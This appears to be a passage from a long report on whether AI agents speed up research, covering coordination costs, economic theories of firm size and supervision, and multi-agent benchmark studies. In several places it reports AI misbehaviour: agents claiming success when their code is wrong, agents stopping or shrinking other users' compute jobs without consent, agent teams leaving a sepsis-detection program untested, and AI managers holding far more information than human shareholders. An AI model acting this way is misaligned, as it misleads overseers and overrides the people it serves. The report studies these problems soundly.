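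All the evidence in *The Novelty Bottleneck* comes from earlier studies that fit its predictions. Apart from METR's 2025 trial, the most relevant are two studies of software firms. In a Google survey of about 39,000 professionals, 75% felt more productive with AI, but for every 25% rise in the use of AI, software delivery tended to be 1.5% lower in throughput and 7.2% less stable. In data from the analytics company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers, the developers wrote more code, but their companies did not deliver software measurably faster. Something in these organisations evidently offset the gains, but it could as easily have been testing, review or poor code as coordination. Both studies concern tools from 2025 or earlier, and neither shows which team size works best. The paper mentions small start-ups that use AI and outperform larger traditional organisations, but it cites no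 source.

### Fourie's forecast of when teams shrink

In *AI and the Research Team*, Fourie (2026), an economist at Stellenbosch University, expects research teams to grow before they shrink. In his model, one laboratory leader with limited attention uses staff and AI to carry out research tasks. AI takes over some of the staff's work, but it also makes tasks cheaper, so the laboratory takes on more research. At first the laboratory expands enough to need more staff despite the automation. Once AI does nearly everything, further automation removes jobs faster than expansion creates them.

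In Fourie's benchmark, a task costs a tenth as much when AI does it as when a human does. His formulas imply that a laboratory's staff, not counting the leader, more than doubles by the time AI does half the tasks. It peaks at about 6.5 times its original size when AI does 93% of them, then falls to zero as AI takes over the rest. This calculation holds wages fixed, which would hardly be realistic if every laboratory tried to hire six times as many people.

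Fourie estimates when team size will peak by converting METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete into the share of research tasks it can do. The forecast applies to fields where AI could in principle do all of the staff's work, and he proposes testing it in theoretical computer science and in algebra and number theory. The median date is early 2027 if researchers adopt AI as soon as it is capable enough, or mid-2028 if adoption and publication take another six months to two years. The forecast depends on researchers eventually handing over nearly all of their tasks to AI. When the share they hand over levels off somewhere between 80% and 100%, team size peaks in only half of his simulations, and in the rest teams never start to shrink.

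In data on 2,279 lead researchers and about 36,000 preprints, Fourie found no sign that AI had changed the number of authors per paper through 2025. This result doesn't count for or against his model, because hardly anyone was using agents for research early enough to affect those papers. In a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026, only 20% used coding agents regularly, and most of the growth in use had come since late December.

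Fourie's forecast could also come true without revealing anything about coordination costs. Teams in his model shrink because AI does the members' work, and the members never have to talk to each other. His disagreement with *The Novelty Bottleneck* about whether teams will grow first is smaller than it looks. That paper is about how many people should work on a project of a given size, while Fourie lets the laboratory take on more research as research gets cheaper. A company could well employ more researchers and put fewer on each project.

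### Fewer questions for colleagues

Direct evidence on k is scarce, and most of it concerns requests for help. Besides the emptier office hours, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that researchers were posting less in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical support. As far as the company knows, the questions have not moved to another channel run by people. Researchers' use of agents for technical help grew notably between January and August, so agents are probably answering many of these questions.

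Employees Anthropic interviewed in 2025 described a similar change. One sends 80% to 90% of questions to Claude, but asks far more questions than before. If this person used to ask colleagues ten questions a week and now asks twenty in total, the colleagues still get two to four. Another had become 80% less dependent on the team, but called the remaining 20% crucial. About half of the interviewees reported no change in how their team collaborates.

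Even if team members asked far fewer questions, the effect on cycle time would be limited, because they would still have to agree on priorities and combine their work. Suppose questions make up half of the coordination cost in the simple model, and AI removes 80% of them. Then k falls from 1 to 0.6. With W at 40, the fastest team has eight people and takes 9.2 days instead of 11.7, so the speed-up rises from 3.3 to 4.2.

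Some of the lost conversations were surely overhead. People learn little from telling a tenth colleague how to restart a crashed job, and the OpenAI team that ended its office hours used the time to improve its systems. But people who answer questions also learn what others are working on and which tools keep breaking. An employee quoted by Anthropic described work as a gift economy of small favours, each creating "a little debt, a little mutual awareness". Asking Claude is faster and creates no debt, but this employee sees each such exchange as "a lost bid for human collaboration".

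People may also learn less about the systems they work on. One engineer Anthropic interviewed explained that people who track down a difficult bug by hand read a lot of unrelated code and documentation, and gradually learn how the whole system works. Claude goes straight to the problem. The effect on junior staff is less clear. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came to them with questions less often, but thought they now got better answers and learned faster. If that is generally true, AI also weakens Brooks's law, because newcomers take up less of their colleagues' time.

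In the simple model, lost knowledge would appear as extra work. If people who talk less repeat each other's experiments or build parts that don't fit together, W might rise from 40 to 50. The project would then take 10.4 days instead of 9.2, which would cancel about half of the time saved by asking fewer questions.

For routine troubleshooting, most of the saving is probably real. Conversations about design and direction are harder to replace, and the interviews suggest that people still have many of them. The savings also appear sooner than the losses. A researcher who asks Claude saves ten minutes today, but the loss may come months later, when something breaks and nobody on the team understands it. One employee told Anthropic about days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Counting help requests won't reveal this loss. A company would have to track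 how often two teams unknowingly run the same experiment, or how long its staff take to fix a failure that Claude can't fix.

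## Testing whether managers and firm size set a limit

Colleagues have to coordinate with each other, and somebody also has to direct their work. Economists have argued since the 1930s that managers can direct only so much before a firm becomes inefficient. If they are right, a company might be unable to make good use of very many AI agents, and research would speed up less than we'd expect from the number of agents. This argument holds only if AI can't do the managing and a limit on firm size also limits the speed of research.

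### Doing work inside the firm or buying it

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why one big firm doesn't produce everything, if managers can coordinate some work more cheaply than markets can. Using a market is costly because a buyer has to find out prices, negotiate, and agree a separate contract for each deal. An employer needs only one contract, in which the employee agrees to follow directions within certain limits. Such a contract is especially useful when the employer can't yet describe what she will want, as is usual in research.

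Directing people also has costs, and they rise as a firm grows. Each additional job may be harder to organise than the last, and managers make more mistakes about where people and equipment would be most useful. A firm therefore tends to grow until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market or having another firm organise it.

AI could lower both the cost of managing staff and the cost of dealing with outside suppliers, since an agent that can brief a colleague can also compare bids and draft a contract. Coase made the same point about the telephone, which helps managers direct distant staff and deal with suppliers. If it helps more with suppliers, it makes firms smaller.

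Suppose a firm needs 100 jobs done. Finding and contracting a supplier costs $500 per job. Organising the first job in-house costs $10, the second $20, and so on, so the firm does 50 jobs itself and contracts out the rest. The table shows what happens if AI halves these invented costs.

| Costs that AI halves | Jobs done inside | Total spent on coordination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | $37,750 |
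| Both | 50 | $18,875 |
| Organising inside only | 100 | $25,250 |
| Buying only | 25 | $22,000 |

In the last row, the firm does half as many jobs itself, yet it spends 42% less on coordination. Firm size is therefore a poor guide to coordination costs. Whichever cost AI lowers, the firm can't pay more than before, because it could always keep its old arrangement.

Coase also expected a firm's internal costs to rise when its activities are very different and when prices are likely to change. Fast AI progress makes the prices of computing and AI labour less predictable, which might favour smaller firms. But these effects are too uncertain to say whether AI will make research companies larger or smaller overall.

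### What gets lost between layers

*Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) gives a more specific reason for large firms to become inefficient. One manager can supervise only a few people, so a growing firm has to add layers of management, and each layer distorts the information that passes through it. Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. In one, eighteen people each copied the previous person's sketch, and a drawing of an owl turned into a recognisable cat. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) reports that newer experiments of this kind have also found that longer chains produce more errors.

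Williamson's measure of control is the share of a superior's intentions that a subordinate actually carries out. If this share is a at every handover, then a firm with n levels, from the director down to the production workers, keeps

control = a^(n − 1)

At a = 0.9, 73% of the director's intentions survive three handovers and 59% survive five. If every manager has ten subordinates, a firm with three handovers has 1,000 production workers and one with five has 100,000. The larger firm produces 81 times as much but pays 100 times as many workers. At some point, another layer adds more to the wage bill than to revenue.

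*Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) restates the model in a way that makes it easy to test how robust this limit is. Suppose production workers earn half of what their output would be worth if nothing got lost, and managers at each level earn 1.5 times as much as the people one level below. With ten subordinates per manager and a = 0.9, the most profitable firm has five levels and 10,000 production workers. With a = 0.95, it has eleven levels and 10 billion production workers, more than the population of the Earth.

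The firm would run out of customers and staff long before it reached the second figure, but the figure shows how much the limit depends on the loss at each handover, which is hard to measure. If AI halved that loss from 10% to 5%, Williamson's mechanism would no longer limit this firm in practice.

AI can prevent some copying errors. Software can pass on a message word for word, and a director can look up the original experiment instead of relying on a summary of a summary. But an agent can receive the exact words and still misunderstand what the director wants. Over several handovers, a benchmark score is also more likely to be passed on intact than a researcher's reasons for distrusting it.

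Williamson's other cause of lost control is directors' limited time. A director who takes on a new department has to give up some of her detailed knowledge of the old ones. A complete record of what everyone did is little use to her if she has no time to read it. An AI summary saves her time, but it is another handover at which important information can be lost.

Managers lose more control when employees have aims of their own. Mookherjee describes a 1978 model by Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz in which people work less when their supervisors are less likely to check on them. Checking is easier with AI agents, since software can record everything they do. Economists disagree about whether this problem limits firm size. Calvo and Wellisz found no limit if employees can't tell when someone is checking on them, a result that van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject. Mookherjee thinks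 economists have not yet fully explained Williamson's losses through people's incentives.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn make the stronger claim, based on a computer simulation, that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a stable environment, because its managers no longer have the information they need to find out what is wrong. This is a reason to keep checking what agents do even while everything seems to go well. But a forecaster can't use it to predict whether the trouble would come after two years or fifty.

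### Spreading one manager's talent

The economist Robert Lucas explained firm size by differences between managers. In the model of Lucas (1978), in *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms*, some people become managers and the rest work for them, and the best managers run the largest firms. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, write a simple version as

output = α × n^θ

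where α is the manager's talent, n is the number of workers, and θ (here a number between 0 and 1) says how well the manager's talent stretches over a larger staff. At θ = 0.8, ten times as many workers produce only 6.3 times as much. The firm stops hiring when one more worker would add less than a wage.

Small differences in talent then lead to large differences in firm size. At θ = 0.8, a manager who is 10% more talented runs a firm that is 61% larger. If better communication raises θ to 0.9, that manager's firm is 2.6 times as large as the less talented manager's. Rosen (1982), in *Authority, Control, and the Distribution of Earnings*, explains that talent at the top matters so much because its effects pass down the chain of command and change how productive everyone else is. For example, excellent engineers achieve little if their director puts them on the wrong project.

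AI could relax this limit by helping one manager direct more people, or by supplying more managers. Suppose a firm grows from 100 workers to 1,000, and an AI system manages as well as its human director. Ten copies could each run a division of 100, and output would rise tenfold instead of 6.3-fold. This works only if the divisions are independent. If they compete for the same chips or build one product together, somebody has to decide between them, and that person's attention is scarce again.

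Better management can also speed up research without enlarging the firm. If AI advice improves a director's choice of projects enough to raise α by 20%, the same staff produces 20% more research.

Some evidence suggests that any limit on firm size moves over time. Marginal Revolution's *Economic growth and the rise of large firms* (2026) describes a paper which finds that very large firms become more common as economies develop, across countries and within countries over time. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on what managers can handle. However, the paper explains the pattern with a model of how firms search for ideas, so it doesn't show that better management tools were the cause.

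### How many agents one person can supervise

The most useful of these theories for a company with AI agents is a model that the economist Luis Garicano published in 2000 and later developed with Esteban Rossi-Hansberg. In the model, workers pass the problems they can't solve up to their manager, who spends time on each one whether or not she knows the answer. The best arrangement is for workers to learn the common problems and for managers to specialise in the rare ones. Alfred Sloan described his job running General Motors in much the same way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

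Let z be the share of problems that a worker solves unaided. Let h be the time a manager needs to help with one problem, as a fraction of the time a worker spends on one. A manager with n workers then needs h × n × (1 − z) of her time for helping. Setting this to 1 gives the largest possible span of control:

span = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

For example, if a worker spends three hours on a problem and a manager needs 18 minutes to help, h is 0.1. The last column assumes an eight-hour day.

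| Share solved unaided (z) | Span of control | Tasks supervised per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 13 | 35 |
| 0.46 | 19 | 49 |
| 0.79 | 48 | 127 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 267 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 2,667 |

The first two rows match the success rates of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour tasks in March and October 2026. Doubling the success rate increases the span by only about 40%, because the manager's work depends on the failure rate, which fell only from 77% to 54%. Small improvements matter far more near the top of the range, where going from 99% to 99.5% success would double the span. A forecaster who extends the recent trend in spans in a straight line could therefore badly underestimate spans once agents become very reliable.

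Counting tasks is safer than counting agents, because a fall in the number of agents per supervisor may only mean that the agents have become faster. If an agent finishes the three-hour task in 20 minutes, it also comes back with problems nine times as often. At a success rate of 46%, one person can then supervise only two agents instead of 19, but together they still get through 49 tasks a day.

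The formula also assumes that workers know when they have failed. An agent may report success when its code is wrong, so someone has to look at the finished work too. If c is the time needed to check each result, measured in the same way as h, the span becomes

span = 1 / (h × (1 − z) + c)

A two-minute check of each result has little effect while agents fail often, lowering the span from 19 to 15 at a success rate of 46%. At 99%, it lowers the span from 1,000 to 83, and even perfect agents could not raise it above 90. A company that has a human check every result therefore loses most of the benefit of very reliable agents. Checking a random sample would save time but let some mistakes through.

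Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI agents to Garicano's model. They assume computing power is abundant, so human time limits how many agents can work with people. If AI is about as knowledgeable as an ordinary worker, it takes over routine work and pushes some people into supervision. If it is as knowledgeable as the existing managers, it answers workers' questions, and some of those managers go back to routine work.

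AI can reduce the best experts' span of control. In one case that Ide and Talamàs plot, h is 0.5 and knowledge is spread evenly over the population. Their formulas imply that, before AI arrives, the top expert supervises about 8.5 of the economy's most capable workers, who solve 76% of problems themselves. Once AI agents can solve 42.5% of problems, she supervises about 3.5 agents instead. The agents need help more often, but they are so much cheaper than her former staff that she earns more. A company's average span of control is therefore a poor measure of how much AI has helped it.

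In this model no firm uses AI to supervise AI, because every agent knows the same things and a second agent could not solve a problem that the first could not. This assumption is too strict for a real laboratory. A larger model may solve a problem that a smaller one cannot, and so may the same model with more time or better information. If agents can solve some of the problems that other agents fail on, fewer problems will reach a person, but those that do will probably be harder and take longer than 18 minutes.

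Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *The Turing Valley*, point out that people also spend time on problems that neither they nor the AI can solve. They assume that people and AI are good at different things, and that the only way to find out who can solve a problem is to try it. How much people achieve then depends on which problems the AI learns to solve. Suppose agents solve 46 of every 100 tasks and pass the other 54 to people, who solve half of those. The agents then improve and solve 60. If people could already do the 14 extra tasks, they now solve only 13 of the 40 that reach them, or about a third. If nobody could do the extra tasks before, people solve 27 of the 40, or about two thirds, so an hour of human attention achieves about twice as much as in the first case.

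None of these spans allows for waiting, because the model leaves out queues and idle time, as Ide and Talamàs note in a footnote. A manager at the maximum span has no spare time, so if problems arrive at random, her queue keeps growing. At a success rate of 46%, the maximum span is 19 agents. With 15 agents, the simple queueing model used for code review implies that a problem needing 18 minutes of work would take about an hour and a half on average, including the wait. With ten agents, it would take about 40 minutes. A company that cares about cycle time should therefore give each supervisor far fewer agents than the formula allows, or let the agents work on something else while they wait.

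### How quickly a firm can add managers

In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), the economist Edith Penrose distinguished between how large a firm can become and how fast it can grow. New managers are not fully useful until they know the firm and have worked with its people, and existing managers must make time to integrate them. Kor and Mahoney (2004) explain that Penrose saw the supply of top managerial and technical talent as the bottleneck on a firm's growth in any given period. Once the new managers have settled in, the firm has spare managerial time, which gives it a reason to expand again. The need to integrate managers may therefore limit how fast a firm grows without limiting its eventual size.

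Suppose a firm has 20 experienced managers who can each spend a quarter of their time on newcomers, and each newcomer takes half a year of an experienced manager's time. The number of managers can then grow by at most 50% a year, so going from 20 to 200 takes almost six years.

Copying a trained AI manager takes minutes. The copy has the information in the original's training and notes, including how the codebase works and why the firm gave up on an earlier approach. If experience consisted only of such information, the firm could have its 200 managers within hours.

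However, part of a manager's experience is her colleagues' knowledge of when to trust her judgement and what she tends to overlook. Copying an AI manager makes this knowledge easier to gain too, since staff who have learned where one copy goes wrong know roughly what to expect from the rest. But they may have to relearn much of it when the company switches to a new model, which AI laboratories do several times a year. Copies are also likely to share blind spots, so twenty copies of one system may all approve a flawed plan for the same bad reason, when one of twenty human managers may well have noticed the flaw.

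Copying would probably remove most of Penrose's limit for routine supervision, where the company can test one copy thoroughly and then use thousands. It would help less with managers who set direction, because there are few successes and failures to learn from and they take a long time to show.

Of the limits economists have proposed, Penrose's bears most directly on the pace of research because it limits how fast a firm can grow. To sustain a faster pace, a laboratory has to keep expanding its research effort unusually quickly. It would soon reach Penrose's limit if it expanded by hiring people, but it could continue for much longer by copying agents if it had enough chips.

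### From firm size to research speed

Even if managers' limits did stop research companies from growing, research could still speed up. Coase compares costs, Williamson's firm chooses how many layers to have, and Lucas's manager chooses how many workers to hire. None of their theories covers how long a project takes. Suppose AI made every manager and worker in Lucas's economy ten times as productive per day. Wages would rise tenfold along with output, so the best size for each firm would stay the same while everything got done ten times as fast.

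The field can also keep growing after one firm has reached its best size, because a competitor may be able to employ people or agents that the first firm can't usefully employ. Dividing the work this way is less efficient than having one perfectly coordinated laboratory, since competitors keep secrets and repeat each other's experiments.

A larger organisation can be faster than a smaller one. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg mention work by the economist Roy Radner showing that hierarchies can reduce delay by processing information in parallel. Suppose a director has to consider 1,000 reports that each take five minutes to read. Reading them alone would take her more than ten working days. If ten managers each read 100 reports and give her a five-minute summary, the reading takes 550 minutes, or a little over a day. The extra layer costs money and loses some detail, but she can decide in about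 a ninth of the time. If agents replace the managers and read everything in seconds, the reading takes little more than the 50 minutes she spends on the summaries.

The sceptics' best reply rests on those 50 minutes. Even if firm size is irrelevant, they can argue that the people who must decide have a fixed amount of attention, however many agents work for them. Mookherjee notes that many people regard top managers' time and attention as one of the most important fixed factors limiting firm size, although economists have found it hard to model. The same scarcity could limit the pace of research in a company of any size.

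Suppose a research director has 20 hours a week for decisions about projects, and each project needs two hours of her time. She can deal with at most ten projects a week. If the firm now completes four a week, agents can raise its throughput by a factor of 2.5 before she runs out of time, even if they could have fifty projects ready. More generally,

largest rise in throughput = (decision time available / decision time used now) × (decision time per project before AI / decision time per project with AI)

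The sceptics' reply is weakest on the second factor, because the hours each project needs can fall even if the director's total hours are fixed. If agents prepare the evidence so well that she needs one hour per project instead of two, the limit rises from 2.5 to 5. If she also lets others decide on half of the projects, it rises to 10. She could also approve a programme of ten related experiments in a single meeting. And if she can approve only ten projects a week, choosing the best ten of fifty should produce more progress per project than choosing the best ten of twelve, provided agents can do the first round of sorting well.

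Each of these shortcuts has a drawback. Delegating a decision adds a handover, where some of the director's intentions get lost. A one-hour briefing may leave out the detail that would have made her say no. A mistake in a large programme wastes more than a mistake in one experiment.

Cycle time depends more on how long decisions wait than on how long they take. In the example firm with its 100-day cycle, deciding takes 15 days, and communicating and integrating the result takes 10. If these phases stayed as they are and everything else became instant, the cycle could be at most 4 times as fast. But much of those 25 days is waiting. If each project needs only two days of people's attention and never has to wait for it, the limit rises to 50 times, though experiments would slow a real firm down long before that. Where the limit falls between 4 and 50 depends on how busy the firm keeps the people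 who decide. If it fills every hour they have, projects will queue for them just as code queues for reviewers.

Whether the attention limit lasts also depends on why people make the decisions. In the standard economic theory that Mookherjee describes, a boss who could process unlimited information would need no managers. Everyone would report what they know to the boss, who would tell them what to do. An AI system might come closer to being such a boss than any person could. But if the AI processes the information and chooses the action, a human boss who signs off on the result decides little.

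Companies currently leave large decisions to people, partly because AI judgement is not yet good enough, as Anthropic's tests suggest. They may also want a person to be accountable for the outcome, and better models would not change that. For the next year or two, it seems reasonable to treat human attention as fixed for decisions such as which research programmes get the most computing power or whether to release a model. That assumption would be wrong for routine approvals, which a company can hand to agents as soon as it trusts them.

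A company could estimate its own limit by recording how many hours its decision-makers spend on each finished project and how long projects wait for their decisions. If the hours per project fall as the company finishes projects faster, the limit is rising. If the hours stay the same and the waits get longer, the company is close to its limit.

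## Judging whether AI agents coordinate more cheaply than people

Copying agents may let a firm add workers and managers much faster than Penrose thought possible, but the copies still have to work together. A team of 200 agents has 19,900 pairs, and if agents spent as much time on each colleague as people do, they would do little except coordinate. A firm can therefore make good use of so many agents only if they coordinate in far less time than people do, or if their work needs little coordination.

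### Why agents might need less coordination

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) expects AI workers to coordinate far better than people because they are digital, regardless of how intelligent each one is. A firm with one excellent AI engineer could run thousands of copies, all with the same detailed knowledge of its systems. It could also copy a whole team that already works well together and give each copy a different project. Copies of a single AI chief executive could fill every management post and review every code change, so all decisions would follow one plan.

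In Patel's imagined firm, a central model also absorbs what every copy learns, and the copies exchange internal representations directly instead of putting them into words. He predicts "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". In a footnote, he allows that words may be worth keeping, because compressing a thought forces the speaker to work out what matters.

Copies would have no careers to protect either. A human researcher may play down a failed experiment because her promotion depends on the project. Patel thinks AI employees would have no such conflict of interest with their firm. But he expects a worse one between the AI managers, who would know everything about the firm, and its human shareholders, who would know almost nothing.

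He is describing future systems that can do nearly anything a person can, and he is only 25% sure that his description is roughly right. Part of the description already applies, since firms can give all copies of today's agents the same written records. At 250 words a minute, a person needs more than three hours to read a 50,000-word project log, and ten people need 33 hours in total. An agent can read it in about a minute. Merging what the copies have learned is still speculative, and the agents in the experiments below shared only text and files.

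### Why copies can get in each other's way

Agents that think alike tend to choose alike, which can be a problem even when they share accurate information. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that read the same record before each sent a request to one of the available resources. A group could complete up to eight jobs. With the model Sol, groups completed 6 on average. They completed 7.25 when each agent also received a different number, but only 5.1 when all nine received the same number.

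The share of requests that went to each resource was almost the same whether the numbers were the same or different. Different numbers helped because they led members of the same group to make different choices, which reduced crowding on any one resource. The numbers also helped with a Gemini model, but not with Haiku, whose agents all chose the same resource every time. A firm can prevent some of this crowding by giving its agents different instructions, but only if the model responds to them.

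Agents can also lose context when they work in a team. A lone agent keeps its whole history in one place, while team members have to summarise theirs in messages, and details get lost much as they do between layers of management.

### Which tasks gain from a team

Whether a team is worth this loss depends heavily on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on six benchmarks. The strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked alone or in four kinds of team, whose members worked independently, reported to a coordinating agent, debated with each other, or both reported to a coordinating agent and debated. Each team had the same total computing budget as a lone agent.

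| Benchmark | Lone agent's success rate | Change with the best kind of team | Change with the worst kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative, so the 81% gain in financial analysis is a rise in the success rate from 35% to 63%. Financial questions divide easily among agents. One can read company filings while another reads the news and a third studies the effect on operations, and a coordinator combines their findings. But the Minecraft tasks had to be done step by step. A lone agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another,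 although every agent could already see the inventory, and used much of its budget on messages.

Teams also tended to do worse than a lone agent once the lone agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because there was less room for improvement. This was the study's most robust finding, and it suggests that better models will make teams less useful on tasks of a given difficulty. The exact threshold is less certain, because the statistical model behind it explains only a little over a third of the variation in success rates. The model does, however, correctly predict the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations it was not fitted to.

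Kim and colleagues measured how well teams used a fixed budget, so their study is less informative about how much time teams could save. A firm in a hurry may pay for four agents that use three times as much computing as one but finish in half the time.

They also estimated how the total number of turns (rounds of reasoning and response) rises with the number of agents, n:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

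Five agents need about 51 turns and ten need about 157, so doubling the team roughly triples the turns. The number of pairs would rise 4.5-fold, so agents do somewhat better than Brooks's arithmetic suggests, but the turns still grow faster than the team. The figure for ten is an extrapolation, because most teams in the study had no more than four agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found something similar in application development, where the amount of text each agent processed was lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger ones.

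Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and 4.4-fold under a coordinator. These figures estimate how much extra computation the failures caused. They are easy to misread as failure rates, but teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as lone agents. Agents pass on each other's mistakes mainly when no one is assigned to look for them. Factual errors fell by 23% on average in teams where a coordinator or other agents checked the work, and rose by 5% where nobody did.

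### Agents that share a codebase

Software is harder to divide than a financial question because two separate changes may not work together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks based on 12 open-source code libraries. In each task, two agents add different features to separate copies of the same code. They can message each other but can't see each other's copy. A program then merges the changes and tests both features. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features.

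The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. This reduced conflicts between their edits but did not significantly raise their success rate. One pair carefully agreed which lines each agent would edit but never discussed which parameter values the code should use. In a manual review of 50 failed runs, 42% of failures occurred because one agent had clearly explained its work but the other acted as if it had not been told. Another 32% occurred because an agent did not do what it had promised, and the rest were due to poor communication.

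Agents can therefore trust each other too little as well as too much. Khatua and colleagues suspect that models ignore true reports from a partner because they are trained to be wary of claims they can't check, which is sensible when a user might be lying. If so, giving agents a shared copy of the code might help more than improving their messages.

On 46 of the tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30% with four. Some decline would be expected even without coordination problems if each extra agent added another part that had to work. If each part worked 83% of the time, independently of the others, two parts would both work 69% of the time and four would all work 47%. The actual rate with four agents was much lower, which suggests that coordination problems contributed to the decline.

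A newer model did not remove the problem by itself. *Relic* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 of these tasks. One agent completed 26, while an ordinary pair completed 13, again half as many. A pair using Relic, a system that adds an organisational layer to the team, completed 28. The added layer made up for the whole loss, but the pair completed only two more tasks than one agent, so the main reason to use a pair would be to finish sooner.

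### One agent for everyone or one each

In a laboratory, each researcher may have her own agent, and these agents compete for the same computers. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this arrangement with a single agent that serves everybody. It used up to five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, in 77 scenarios.

The scenarios closest to AI research gave 4 to 16 researchers a shared overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible value, while a team of Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30%. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that took any action fell from 82% to 25% with one GPT-5.6 model and from 66% to 10% with Claude Sonnet 5. Agents running on GPT or Qwen models also stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times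 per run.

Adding a lead agent told to rank jobs by value made the Claude teams outperform the single agent with four or eight users, but not with sixteen. In another set of scenarios, agents competed to get their code merged before a release, and telling them the release manager's priorities had a similar effect. In a third, agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic, and clearer rules about when to displace a routine appointment solved most of the problem.

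The table combines these results with those from paired coding. The percentages are success rates for coding and the clinic, and shares of the best possible value for the rest.

| Task and model | One agent | Ordinary team | Better-organised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired coding, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 50% | about 25% | – |
| Paired coding, Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 28% | 60% |
| Computing budget, Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | above one agent for 4 or 8 users |
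| Computing budget, Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | above one agent for 4 or 8 users |
| Merging code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% | 97% |
| Merging code, Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic, Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% | 92% |
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 71% | 95% |

Opus 5 teams did better than Sonnet 5 teams, but so did a single Opus 5 agent, and the gap between one agent and an ordinary team did not shrink consistently. The improvements in the last column may be partly due to clearer priorities rather than better teamwork, since the same instructions might have helped a single agent too.

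Paliskara and colleagues tested agents that placed a group order or booking in which one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent this request, but had it in view when committing in only 47% to 67% of cases. The researchers reran failed cases with software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the block. Reading quickly doesn't help agents coordinate if their software lets them act before they read.

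### Work that nobody checks as a whole

A team can also complete every assigned part and still produce a bad result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. These goals were incompatible, because catching 27 of the 28 test cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient. Either one agent wrote the whole program, or a project-manager agent divided the work among eight coders.

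With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five Claude models in the study, the share of cases the team's program caught was 59 percentage points lower than the lone agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A stronger model therefore doesn't reliably make a safer team, and a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another.

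Programs that caught fewer cases also cost less, so these gaps reflect a different trade-off and don't show that the teams were less productive. In an earlier study, summarised on Anthropic's alignment blog, agent teams produced more effective solutions than single agents but followed their developers' intended values less well.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely than lone agents to test the complete program, notice that it was missing patients or try to fix it. Accounting for these three behaviours reduces the lone agent's average advantage from 24 points to 4. The explanation works less well for news recommendation, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

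Group chats and reviews of each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to name a safety lead, who could change any file, and have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. On the sepsis task, the lead alone raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points over an ordinary team, the specification alone by 15, and both together by 32. The lead made agents more likely to test and repair the whole program, while the specification seems to have made their individual choices more cautious. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other models may respond differently.

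This suggests that adding reviewers may not help a research team if each reviewer checks only one part of the work. The data code and evaluation code for a training run can each be correct but fit together incorrectly, so a person or an AI has to be responsible for the overall result.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

The most encouraging evidence for agent teams is Anthropic's April 2026 study of weak models supervising stronger ones. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's score and the score the strong model could reach with correct answers, while the agents closed 97%. If those two scores were 60 and 80, the humans would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4.

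Anthropic reports that the researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work, and that the agents then worked for five more days. According to the news site The Decoder, the agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction, and they shared a forum and a server that scored their methods.

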